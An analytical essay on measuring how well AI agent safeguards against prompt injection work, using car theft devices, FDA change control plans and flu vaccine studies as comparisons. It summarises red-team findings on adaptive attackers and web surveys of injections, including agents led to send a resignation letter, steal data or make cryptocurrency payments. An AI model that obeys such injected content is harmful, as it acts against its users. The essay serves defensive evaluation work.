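Cutting the safeguard's failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts to about 10%. But sending a thousand emails, which costs very little, brings the chance back to 63%. The programmer Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one successful theft of private data.

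Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can move the 63% in either direction.

The chance that at least one attack succeeds goes down when the 1% success rate is an average over very different targets. Suppose one assistant in a hundred always follows injected instructions, perhaps because of how its owner configured it, and the other 99 never do. The average rate is still 1%, but a hundred emails to one assistant picked at random now have only a 1% chance of producing any success, because if the first email fails, the rest will too. The chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is a convex function of *p*, so for a given average, unequal targets always make a long run of failures more likely than equal ones do. Repeating the same crude message has much the same effect, since an assistant that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

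The figure rises when the attacker learns. If one version of an email in a hundred always works and the others never do, the attacker may need about a hundred tries to find it. After that, every email he sends succeeds, against every owner of the same product. He can also search on his own copy of the assistant, so that the first hostile email the victim receives already works.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) measured the effect of repeated attempts in 21 scenarios, with one language model attacking and another defending. The attacker could learn from earlier rounds, but the defender had no memory of them. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time, so repetition alone might explain much of the increase for a defender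 that started at 1%. For a defender that started near zero, either the attacker must have learned something or the first-round figure was too imprecise to rely on.

In the same experiment, the risk was spread unevenly across scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference that Jain and colleagues regard as negligible. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. The number of trials was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 36% to 80%. Someone choosing between the two models by their averages would learn almost nothing about that scenario, yet an attacker who found it would concentrate on it.

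63% is probably too low for a determined attacker targeting a widely sold assistant and too high for a spammer who sends everyone the same message.

### When an attack search finds nothing

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave the same way whether or not the text they read contained an injection. On AgentDojo's static attacks, the success rate against Gemma, an open model from Google, fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness. They then ran an adaptive attack program published by other researchers, and it never succeeded against most combinations of model and defence. They could have reported this failure as settling whether the defences withstand adaptive attackers, as a developer might hope to do, but they decided against it.

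The program improves its attacks by learning from the ones that work, but none had worked, so it had nothing to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues wrote that a failed search is not evidence of robustness against adaptive attackers. They left the runs out of their results and claimed robustness only against static attacks.

The rule of three also cannot show that the failure rate is below 1% after 300 failed attempts here, because one program's attempts sample only that program's ideas, and the next attacker may have others. Testing can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, since an unsuccessful search shows only that one attacker with one budget did not find one. Nasr and colleagues reach the same conclusion about testing in general, arguing that the most support a test can give a defence is a hard attempt to break it that fails.

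The strength of the attacks in a test therefore matters a great deal, and testers can check it. Medical laboratories use positive controls for a similar purpose. If a culture dish grows no bacteria, the technician checks that the same kind of dish does grow them from a sample known to be infected. The equivalent for an agent is to run the attack program on the same model without the safeguard. If the program fails there too, it is too weak to show whether the safeguard works.

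It also helps if the tester wants to break the defence. In tests by He and colleagues, their own defence allowed an average of 2.9% of adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and 7.5% for the worst attack, or three cases in 40. This may be a real advance, but the inventors of most of the 12 retested defences also reported good figures. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier case in image recognition, in which researchers broke 13 defences that their inventors had already tested adaptively. Such a figure is probably best treated as provisional until outsiders with the time and motive to break the defence have tested it.

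Even then, it may stop holding as attackers become more capable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that models that look robust on public benchmarks still fail against a stronger attacker.

### What attackers do on the open web

All these experiments measure what a capable attacker could do. The evidence about what attackers are actually doing is more reassuring.

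Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Injections found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

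Few of these injections look like serious crime. Site operators placed about four fifths of those found in the crawl, often to annoy or detect the AI programs that visit their pages. In the whole collection, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

Injected instructions don't work very well. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Some smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept more of its original structure, compliance dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarising is a fairly harmless task, though, and the trials don't show what an agent with a payment tool would have done.

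Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions for AI programs to stay away. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these seemed to be mostly individual experiments that didn't use the more advanced methods researchers had already published. Malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate they would triple in a year, but Google gave no counts, and a rise over three months may not last.

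Criminals appear to have become more interested since then. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

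Both web searches started from known phrases, so most of what they could find was crude. They might well have missed the email that OpenAI reproduced, with its routine talk of restructuring. Common Crawl also contains no private email, where the assistant does most of its reading, and little from the large social networks. The searches are good evidence that crude injections are rare on public web pages, but much weaker evidence that skilled ones are rare there.

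### Average risk and worst-case risk

The web figures allow a rough estimate of what an ordinary user faces today. An assistant that read 1,000 randomly chosen web pages a day would come across about three pages with injections in a year:

365,000 × 9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 2.9.

If the agent obeyed 1% of the injected instructions, it would do so about once in 34 years. At 8%, it would do so about once in four years, and the result would usually be a silly summary. This is a small risk for a single user. But a company with a million such users would have around 29,000 obeyed injections a year even at 1%, so it has reason to care about the average rate, though none of its customers would notice it.

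The estimate doesn't help people whom an attacker has singled out, because the content they receive isn't a random sample of the internet. The finance director of a large firm, for example, may receive email from someone who has bought the same assistant, practised on it for a week and knows which bank her firm uses. The adaptive results are the relevant ones for her, and they suggest that a filter that is nearly perfect on a static test may give her little protection.

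When people disagree about whether a safeguard "works", they often disagree about which of these two people to protect. Willison's verdict of "effectively worthless" is about right for the finance director, but it seems too harsh for the ordinary user, whose attackers mostly send stock phrases. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but they still think filters have practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks.

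A static test takes little effort and shows whether a safeguard stops attacks already in circulation. It is most informative when the safeguard fails, since a defence that cannot stop old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. It can also show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. Adaptive tests better show what a motivated opponent could achieve with a given amount of effort, which developers need to know before they give an agent access to payments or confidential files. Neither kind of test measures how often attacks occur. Developers have to observe real traffic to learn that, and the results go out of date as attackers change their methods or move on to easier targets, as some car thieves do.

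The average can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Google expects attacks to increase because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper to produce. A developer who relied on the low rates of early 2026 would be assuming that criminals will keep ignoring methods that researchers have already published. That assumption may be acceptable for an agent that summarises web pages, since the developer can respond when attacks arrive, but with bank transfers the developer would discover the problem only after money had gone missing.

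## Car theft devices and trials in which the thieves react

A developer could run a randomised trial, as drug companies do, to measure how much money or how many documents a safeguard saves in ordinary use. The developer would give the safeguard to some users and not to others, then compare their losses.

Random assignment matters because people who switch on a safeguard themselves may also have better passwords, or may have switched it on because someone had already attacked them. Assigning it by chance makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, and both groups are followed over the same months. The group without the safeguard therefore shows what would have happened to the other group without it. If their losses differ by more than chance would explain, the safeguard is the likely cause.

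That reasoning also assumes that treating one person does not change another person's outcome, which statisticians call no interference. The assumption holds for a blood pressure pill but fails for many vaccines, because vaccinated people pass on less disease. A trial that vaccinated half a village would understate the benefit, since the other half would fall ill less often too. A trial of a car theft device can likewise understate the benefit if thieves also steal fewer unprotected cars, or overstate it if thieves who see a good lock steal a neighbour's car instead. Economists and criminologists have measured both effects in car theft.

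### A hidden tracker

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If someone steals the car, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack and about 60% of stolen cars overall. Cars with LoJack have no sticker identifying them, so thieves can't tell which cars to avoid.

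Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was on sale, and more modestly in the rest of the state. They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. A car's own risk of theft is far below one in three, so most of the prevented thefts must have involved other people's cars. LoJack owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Anyone who stole cars for a living would eventually take one with a LoJack transmitter, and thieves who did were three times as likely to be arrested. In Los Angeles, the device also led police to 53 "chop shops", where criminals break up stolen cars for parts.

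A randomised trial inside a city with LoJack would have missed nearly all of its deterrent effect. Suppose researchers had put LoJack in 1,000 Boston cars and left another 1,000 without it. Thieves could not tell the cars apart, so they would have stolen about as many from each group, and the researchers might have concluded that LoJack does not prevent theft. Boston's theft rate fell by half after LoJack arrived. Some of that decline may have had other causes, but comparing the two groups could not have detected LoJack's share of it.

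### Locks that thieves can recognise

Ayres and Levitt contrast LoJack with precautions that criminals can see, such as deadbolts, which may shift crime to people who lack them. *Lojack as a collective good* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, applies the argument to the Club, a bar locked across the steering wheel. A thief who sees the bar through the window can take the car parked behind. This argument is plausible, but the measurements concern factory-fitted devices, which thieves could recognise from a car's age or model.

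A steering column lock stops the wheel from turning without the key. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) describes how British manufacturers began fitting the locks in 1970, but only to new cars. New cars' share of stolen vehicles in a study sample fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Over the same period, total thefts rose by 42% and the risk to older cars nearly doubled, so comparing new cars with old ones would have overstated the locks' benefit. West Germany had required the locks on all cars and most motorcycles, old and new, by mid-1962. Its total thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960.

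Displacement, the movement of crime from protected targets to others, is usually only partial. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) studied LoJack in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain models in four states. Dealers advertised this, which in effect made the device visible, whereas in Boston it had been secret. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year, while thefts of the same models in other states rose by 22 a year, so a little under a fifth of the prevented thefts had moved. Such estimates can be fragile. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states.

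The engine immobiliser, which prevents a car from starting without its key, gives a similar picture. The European Union required it in all new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, estimated that in the Netherlands it cut theft of the cars that had it by about 75% and raised theft of older cars by about 25%. A direct comparison of the two kinds of car would have shown a reduction of

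1 − 0.25/1.25 = 80%.

That is close to the true figure for a protected car, but a poor estimate of the overall fall in theft. An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* put that fall at 50%, and the published version lowered the estimate to 40%.

### The Hyundai and Kia update

Many Hyundais and Kias sold in the United States had no immobiliser. Starting in 2021, social media videos helped spread instructions for stealing them. In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software update. Once the driver has locked an updated car with the key fob, it starts only with the key in the ignition. The car also gets a window sticker to warn thieves.

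*Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Highway Loss Data Institute, 2025) evaluated the update using insurance claims. Hyundai and Kia supplied the identification numbers of eligible cars and the dates of any updates. The institute compared claims per insured car per year in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the model, the state, how built-up the area was, the driver's age and several other factors. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle.

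Updated cars also had 50% more vandalism claims. The institute thinks the damage probably came from thieves who broke in and then failed to start the car. If so, many thieves either overlooked the sticker or did not believe it. A broken window generally costs less than a stolen car, so the update probably still saved owners money, but less than one would estimate from the theft figure alone.

Owners chose whether to get the update rather than being assigned it at random. Those who got it may also have been more likely to park in a garage, and an insurer's records do not capture every such habit. Thieves may also have distorted the comparison. The 46% figure is too high if the sticker sent them to cars without one, and too low if thieves who had failed to start two Kias gave up on Kias altogether.

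The totals suggest that something reduced theft of cars without the update as well. In the District of Columbia and Minnesota, which had the highest rates, up to 73% of eligible Hyundais had the update by the end of 2024. Even if the whole country had reached that share, a 46% reduction confined to updated cars would have lowered the total by only about

0.73 × 0.46 ≈ 34%.

Theft claims for eligible Hyundais fell 71% between mid-2023 and December 2024. The institute thinks the update and greater public awareness may have deterred thieves from trying any of these cars. Alternatively, a social media craze may have passed.

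The measured benefit of the update shrank as theft of the other cars fell. In the Highway Loss Data Institute's first report under the same title (2024), the reduction was 53%. Theft was falling in both groups, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might think that thieves were learning to beat the software.

### Two hundred attacks on two thousand accounts

None of these studies concerns AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference, though the arithmetic is the same. Suppose 2,000 people use the email assistant, and attackers succeed 200 times a month, doing the same harm each time. The developer gives a new safeguard to 1,000 accounts chosen at random. Before the safeguard is added, each group of 1,000 accounts suffers 100 successful attacks a month.

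If attackers can see which accounts have the safeguard, they may concentrate on the others, so that 20 attacks hit protected accounts and 180 hit unprotected ones. The trial then shows a reduction of 1 − 20/180, or 89%, although there are still 200 attacks and the safeguard has only moved 80 of them from one group of customers to the other.

Now suppose the safeguard is hidden and stops half of the attacks on accounts that have it. Attackers cannot tell which accounts to avoid, and some quit because so many of their attempts fail. They make 80 attempts instead of 200, split evenly between protected and unprotected accounts. Twenty succeed against the protected accounts and 40 against the rest. Comparing the two groups shows a 50% reduction, but the total number of successful attacks has fallen by 70%, from 200 to 60.

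| What happens | Protected accounts | Other accounts | Reduction the trial reports | Real fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible safeguard, every prevented attack moves | 20 | 180 | 89% | 0% |
| Visible safeguard, 18% move, as in Mexico | 20 | 114 | 82% | 33% |
| Hidden safeguard, some attackers quit | 20 | 40 | 50% | 70% |

The trial ranks the three cases in exactly the wrong order. The protected accounts receive 20 attacks in each case, and only the comparison group changes.

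But an unchanged total is no reason to drop the safeguard. The trial doesn't test what would happen if all 2,000 accounts had it, when attackers would have no easier accounts among them to turn to. Germany's experience with steering locks suggests that protecting everyone can reduce crime even if protecting only some people mostly moves it to others.

The amount of displacement probably depends on how much effort each attack takes. A car thief can take only so many cars in a night, so he has to choose. A spammer can send the same hostile email to every account with almost no extra effort, and blocking it in one inbox does not free him to attack another. Displacement seems more likely with attackers who spend days studying a company before writing to its finance director, because their time is limited and they have a reason to find out which companies are easy targets.

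Preventing an accident does not shift it to someone else, as preventing a theft can. If a confirmation prompt stops an AI assistant from deleting one owner's contracts, nobody else's contracts are in greater danger, so an ordinary randomised trial should measure the effect well. Accidents may make up much of the problem. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which catalogued publicly reported agent failures, found that most harm outside the laboratory came from incidents without an attacker. The catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people like to write about, and a quiet data theft is less likely to become public than a deleted database.

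### What exists for agents

No known published study compares real users who received an agent safeguard with real users who did not. Companies may have run such trials privately, but they publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23.

The nearest equivalent is a laboratory comparison. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail for a coding agent in 300 runs of 100 tasks, and three reviewers compared each run with the same agent's behaviour without the guardrail. They judged that the guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and had an adverse effect in 32, mostly because harmless work went unfinished. In seven of those 32, the agent did something abnormal that it had not done without the guardrail. This is better evidence than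 a count of blocked actions because it includes the guardrail's adverse effects. But the runs used test tasks, so no attacker could move to another target or give up.

### Running a trial when attackers can move

A developer can randomise whole organisations or regions instead of individual accounts. If everyone at a company has the safeguard, an attacker cannot avoid it by targeting a different employee. The attacker can still move to another company, much as the thefts in Mexico moved across state borders, and borders hinder attackers less online. The best groups to randomise are those that attackers rarely move between, perhaps customers who work in different languages.

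For the same total number of accounts, a trial with larger groups gives less information, because accounts at one company share an administrator and often the same attackers. If each company has *m* accounts and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the total number of accounts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 companies of 100 accounts each and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so 2,000 accounts give about as much information as 336 independent ones.

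The developer can also measure interference directly by varying the share of accounts that get the safeguard. In half the companies, chosen at random, one account in five gets it, and in the other half four in five do. The developer then compares attacks on the unprotected accounts in the two groups. If these accounts are attacked more at the companies with more protection, attackers are switching to them from protected accounts, and if they are attacked less, the safeguard is deterring attacks on them too.

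Defenders can cause interference too. After the 1994 terrorist attack on a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, the government posted police around the clock on blocks with Jewish institutions. Researchers later measured the effect on car theft by comparing these blocks with others. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) point out in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* that police had moved from the unprotected blocks to the protected ones, so policing had changed on the comparison blocks too. A company's trial would have the same flaw if its security staff watched the trial accounts more closely and the rest less.

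Tracking total harm alongside the difference between groups helps in any trial design. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* reported that claims for Hyundai and Kia as a whole were still rising in 2023, even while updated cars were doing better than the others. Between the first and second halves of the year, theft claims rose from 11.5 to 11.7 per 1,000 insured cars a year, and vandalism claims rose from 6.8 to 9.

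A change in total thefts has to be measured against a baseline. Gonzalez-Navarro used the years before LoJack arrived, because once thieves switch to other cars, thefts of those cars no longer show what would have happened without LoJack. But totals also change for unrelated reasons. Webb notes that motorcycle theft in West Germany fell dramatically in the 1980s after a helmet law, presumably because a thief without a helmet now attracted attention. For an agent, a new model or a wave of publicity about an attack could change the total just as much.

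Finally, the developer has to repeat the measurement after attackers have had time to respond. Dutch car thieves needed about ten years to find a way to disable immobilisers, but the attackers in the adaptive tests of injected instructions needed only a few rounds. A trial that ends after a first month of good results may therefore measure little more than how well the safeguard works before attackers adapt. If the developer waits longer, however, it may have replaced the model by the second measurement.

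## Products that change after approval, from flu vaccines to agents

Some medical products also change while in use, and medicine has two ways of keeping the evidence about them current. The maker of an AI medical device can agree on changes with the FDA in advance. Flu vaccine makers change their product without running a new efficacy trial, and public health agencies measure how well each season's version works after people have received it.

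### A plan for future changes

Software for detecting cancer in medical images often improves when its maker retrains it on more images. Normally the maker needs the FDA's permission for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the maker instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) gives the agency's current, nonbinding recommendations.

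A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each specific change and whether a person or the software will make it. The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, with those of the unmodified device.

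FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the recommendations, includes an invented example. An imaging system highlights possible cancers in real time, and its plan lets the maker retrain it to work faster as long as its accuracy stays above set levels. The retrained system processes images 20% faster and is as accurate as before, so the maker can release it and only has to document the change. The maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug sold with it. The plan doesn't cover dose changes, and this one could affect safety, so the maker has to apply again.

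A plan also cannot give a device a new intended use, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Even a listed change falls outside the plan if the maker departs from the agreed methods or misses a pass mark. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that a maker that cannot resolve a failed test has to record the failure and drop the change. If a maker releases a change that departs from the plan without authorisation, the FDA may take enforcement action, including seizing the device.

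### A vaccine that changes with the virus

Flu viruses mutate constantly, and a vaccine protects much less well when it doesn't match the circulating viruses. FDA's *Recommendations for the Strain Composition of Influenza Virus Vaccines* (2026) describes how officials choose new strains. A network of 165 institutions in 135 countries tracks which viruses are spreading. Laboratories test how well antibodies from vaccinated people and infected ferrets recognise these viruses. Manufacturers add the chosen strains through a supplement to their existing licence. According to CDC's *2026-2027 Flu Season*, all three strains in the US vaccine changed this year.

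Officials have to forecast which flu strains will spread, because the vaccine takes about six months to make. The forecast for the 2025–26 season missed subclade K, which became the dominant variant that winter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first identified it in June 2025, after officials had chosen the strains.

*Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, by Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, used data on 142,494 patients to measure how well the mismatched vaccine worked. In children, the vaccine cut outpatient visits for flu by 38–41% and hospital admissions by 41%. In adults, it cut visits by 22–34% and admissions by 30%.

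They had no randomised control group. All the patients had sought care for an acute respiratory illness and taken a flu test. Those who tested positive were the cases, and those who tested negative were the controls. If the vaccine works, fewer of the cases should be vaccinated. Effectiveness is one minus the odds ratio, which is the odds of vaccination among the cases divided by the odds among the controls. Among adults in hospital, 37% of the cases and 40% of the controls had had the vaccine, which gives

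1 − (0.37/0.63) / (0.40/0.60) ≈ 12%.

Maloney and colleagues reached the published figure of 30% by adjusting for age, place, date of illness and other factors. More than half of that estimate depends on the adjustment, which did not account for underlying illnesses or earlier flu vaccinations. However, the design removes one large source of error because it compares only people who go to a doctor when ill.

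NOTUS's *FDA's Vaccine Upheaval Has Pharma Worried About the Flu Shot* quotes a 2025 memo in which Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine regulator, called the annual framework an "evidence-based catastrophe", partly because it relied on poor surrogates. He suggested requiring randomised trials, according to CIDRAP's *FDA vaccine advisers to meet to recommend strains for fall flu shots*. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that requiring trials might be too slow for a virus that keeps evolving.

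Prasad is right that antibody tests are surrogates, but results from a trial of each year's vaccine would probably come after much of the season had passed. A mediocre vaccine that arrives on time can still do a lot of good. In 2022–23, when effectiveness was also about 30%, Maloney and colleagues say vaccination prevented an estimated 71,000 hospital admissions and 4,300 deaths.

### Seven releases in twelve days

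Agents change far more often than flu vaccines. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went from version 2.1.83 to 2.1.269 between March 23 and September 11, 2026, according to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026). That is about seven version numbers a week, though some may never have reached users. A more detailed Anthropic changelog (2026) lists seven dated releases in the 12 days from October 30 to November 10.

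Most of the changes are small, such as a new menu or a clearer warning. But between mid-April and late July Anthropic also introduced four new default models, each for at least some customers.

The safeguards changed too. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a program that judges whether each action is safe. Anthropic released it as a preview in March. In June it began blocking commands that destroy unsaved work unless the user had asked for that, and on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on three types of plan. On November 9, Anthropic stopped asking users to approve actions taken by "mods", add-ons that Claude can write itself, even where the user's own rules required a prompt. Rules that forbid an action outright still applied. A measurement taken on November 8 of how often the agent asks for permission would have been out of date two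 days later.

OpenAI's agents have changed at a similar pace. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT Work, which carries out office tasks, received new models on September 22, September 29 and October 26. On September 14, the company changed the default for new health data connections so that ChatGPT no longer asks each time before using the data for low-risk actions. In November, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), some users' agents gained a wallet for purchases, each of which the user must approve.

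Sometimes a developer withdraws the whole product. Atlas was the browser in which OpenAI's own attacker got an agent to send a resignation letter. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reported that OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and was moving its agent functions into other products. The 2025 tests of Atlas may still be useful to researchers, but they are weak evidence about the products that replaced it.

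### Changes that a plan cannot cover

If the email assistant's developer had to follow a change control plan, it could write that it will retrain the filter on newly discovered attacks, provided the filter still stops 95% of a reserved set of attacks and the assistant still completes 70% of ordinary tasks. That closely resembles the FDA's example of the faster imaging system.

| Change | Who makes it | Could a plan cover it? |
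|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Developer | Yes, with pass marks |
| Reworded instructions to the model | Developer | Yes, if the tests cover the behaviour they affect |
| New model | Developer | Only in part |
| Power to make payments | Developer | No, because it is a new use |
| New tools on a website | Website owner | No |
| Different data from a connected calendar | Calendar company | No |
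| New kind of hostile email | Attacker | No |

A new model is a poor fit for the plan because the FDA wants changes narrow enough to test one by one, and a new model can affect everything from the assistant's writing style to how readily it deletes files. The developer could list the behaviours it will test, but not all those that might change.

The last three changes in the table differ because they can happen without a release from OpenAI, so there is no new version to test and no moment at which its plan would apply. For example, since August 31, ChatGPT's desktop browser has been able to find and use tools that a website supplies on its own pages, without a separate connection. The website's owner can presumably change such a tool at any time. An attacker can likewise write a more effective email without OpenAI releasing anything.

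The developer can still plan its response, for instance by promising to retrain the filter within a week of finding a new attack. That promise does not cover the period before anyone notices the attack.

Medical devices have a milder version of this problem. A hospital may buy a new scanner whose images differ from those on which a software maker tested its product. But scanners come from a few known companies, and the FDA allows plans for adding new image sources once the software maker has tested them. The developer of an email assistant cannot test every website and correspondent before the assistant encounters them.

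### The cost of starting afresh

Suppose the developer wants to show that the assistant makes a harmful mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. By the rule of three, this takes

3 / (1/10,000) = 30,000

clean runs. If each weekly release starts afresh, the developer needs 52 × 30,000 = 1.56 million runs a year. At Claude Code's pace in early November, it would need over six million.

Even a very good assistant would often fail this test. Suppose its true failure rate is 1 in 300,000, thirty times lower than the limit. Each set of 30,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure, so the assistant would fail about five of its 52 tests a year. The developer could allow one failure per test, but would then need about 47,400 runs per test for the same confidence.

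The computing may be affordable for a large company. If a run costs ten cents, 30,000 runs cost $3,000 per release. Judging the results is harder. At two minutes per run, checking them by hand takes 1,000 hours per release, or a week's work for 25 people. A program can check whether the assistant paid the right company, but it may not be able to detect whether an email to a client was tactless or revealed something confidential.

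The 30,000 runs also have to be independent, so repeating 500 tasks 60 times each would not be enough. Even independent runs would bound only the rate of accidents, not the rate of successful attacks.

### When old evidence still counts

Starting afresh every week is too strict if most releases barely affect the assistant's behaviour. Statisticians sometimes handle older data by counting it at a discount. If the developer runs *N* tests on every release, and each new release reduces the weight of all earlier runs to a fraction *a*, the total evidence settles at

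*N* + *aN* + *a*²*N* + … = *N* / (1 − *a*).

To keep this total at 30,000, the developer needs the following numbers of new runs:

| Share of earlier evidence kept at each release | Runs per weekly release | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1.56 million |
| Half | 15,000 | 780,000 |
| Nine tenths | 3,000 | 156,000 |

The saving is large, but someone has to choose *a*, and old test results cannot show how much a new release has changed. The discount also assumes that releases differ moderately. With 3,000 new runs, the chance of revealing a new fault is 95% if it causes harm once in 1,000 tasks, but only 45% if it causes harm once in 5,000, which is still twice the permitted rate. Thousands of clean runs from earlier versions then make the faulty release look safe.

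When a product changes after approval, it helps to ask which evidence the change affects. In the dispute over flu vaccine trials, the Infectious Diseases Society of America argued that a vaccine's basic mechanism and safety profile stay the same when its strains change. On that view, decades of safety evidence still apply, but effectiveness has to be measured again every season.

Agent safeguards divide in a similar way. An assistant without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, whichever model it runs on. Evidence for that restriction stays valid until someone changes the software or connects another tool. The model's habit of ignoring suspicious requests comes from its training, so evidence about that habit should count for little once the developer replaces the model. This gives developers another reason to prefer restrictions outside the model when the loss of usefulness is tolerable.

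Comparing each release only with the one before it is also risky. Suppose the developer accepts a drop of half a percentage point in the share of attacks stopped with each release, because so small a difference is probably noise. After 52 releases, the safeguard could be 26 points worse without having failed a test. The FDA's impact assessment avoids this by comparing every modified version with the original device.

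Customers can slow updates themselves, because since June Anthropic has let organisations restrict Claude Code to an approved range of versions. An employer that tested one version each quarter would need only 120,000 runs a year, but it would wait up to three months for security fixes. The safeguard could still change, because part of auto mode's checking happens on Anthropic's servers, where the company can presumably change it without updating the version on the employer's computers.

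### What automated retesting can replace

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps testing the AI in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. The company collects new attacks from its own testers, attack programs, outside researchers it pays for discoveries, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. A program then generates variations, some for retraining the defences and some for testing them. Finally, Google simulates attacks on the applications with and without each improvement.

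This is close to what a good modification protocol would require. It includes a control, can run far more often than human testing could, and should catch an update that brings back an old weakness. Google can also block an urgent attack by changing a setting, which is quicker than retraining a model.

Gavish gives no attack success rates, though, and the tests probably don't show whether a filter would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. Google reserves some of the generated variations for testing, but they come from the same catalogued attacks as the variations in the training set. The FDA recommends that test data for medical AI come from different hospitals than the training data, for much the same reason. The equivalent for a filter would be to test it on whole families of attacks that were kept out of its training.

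Automated tests also cannot show how a tired person answers approval prompts, or how much money customers lose. For losses, developers could borrow the method of the flu studies. Suppose a security team investigates 600 accounts whose owners have reported something suspicious. It finds that prompt injection caused 200 of the incidents and that the other 400 had unrelated causes, such as stolen passwords. If the filter was on in 60 of the injection cases and 200 of the others, its estimated effectiveness is

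1 − (60/140) / (200/200) ≈ 57%.

This method needs no trial and no count of everything the assistant did, but it relies on owners noticing that something is wrong, which they often won't when an attacker has only copied a file. It would also mislead if the filter displayed warnings, because owners with the filter would then report more injections and the filter would look worse than it is. Attackers who avoided protected accounts would make it look better than it is, as they would in a trial.

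### Viruses and attackers

Flu vaccination works moderately well even though the virus keeps changing. Those changes come from random mutation, and the variants that escape people's immunity spread. The virus therefore can't adapt to next winter's vaccine before people start receiving it.

An attacker can do roughly that with an agent, and can also read its documentation. Anthropic's release notes list several of the actions that auto mode blocks and the week in which it began to block them. Users need this information, but it might also help someone look for an action that isn't listed. The FDA recommends that device makers publish a summary of their planned changes, test methods and pass marks. Such a summary for an imaging system helps doctors and gives no one a reason to cheat, but one for a filter would show attackers what to practise against.

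However, secrecy helps only a little. In the retest of MELON, attackers who did not know about the defence still succeeded in most scenarios. A developer can reasonably publish its methods and results while keeping the test attacks private.

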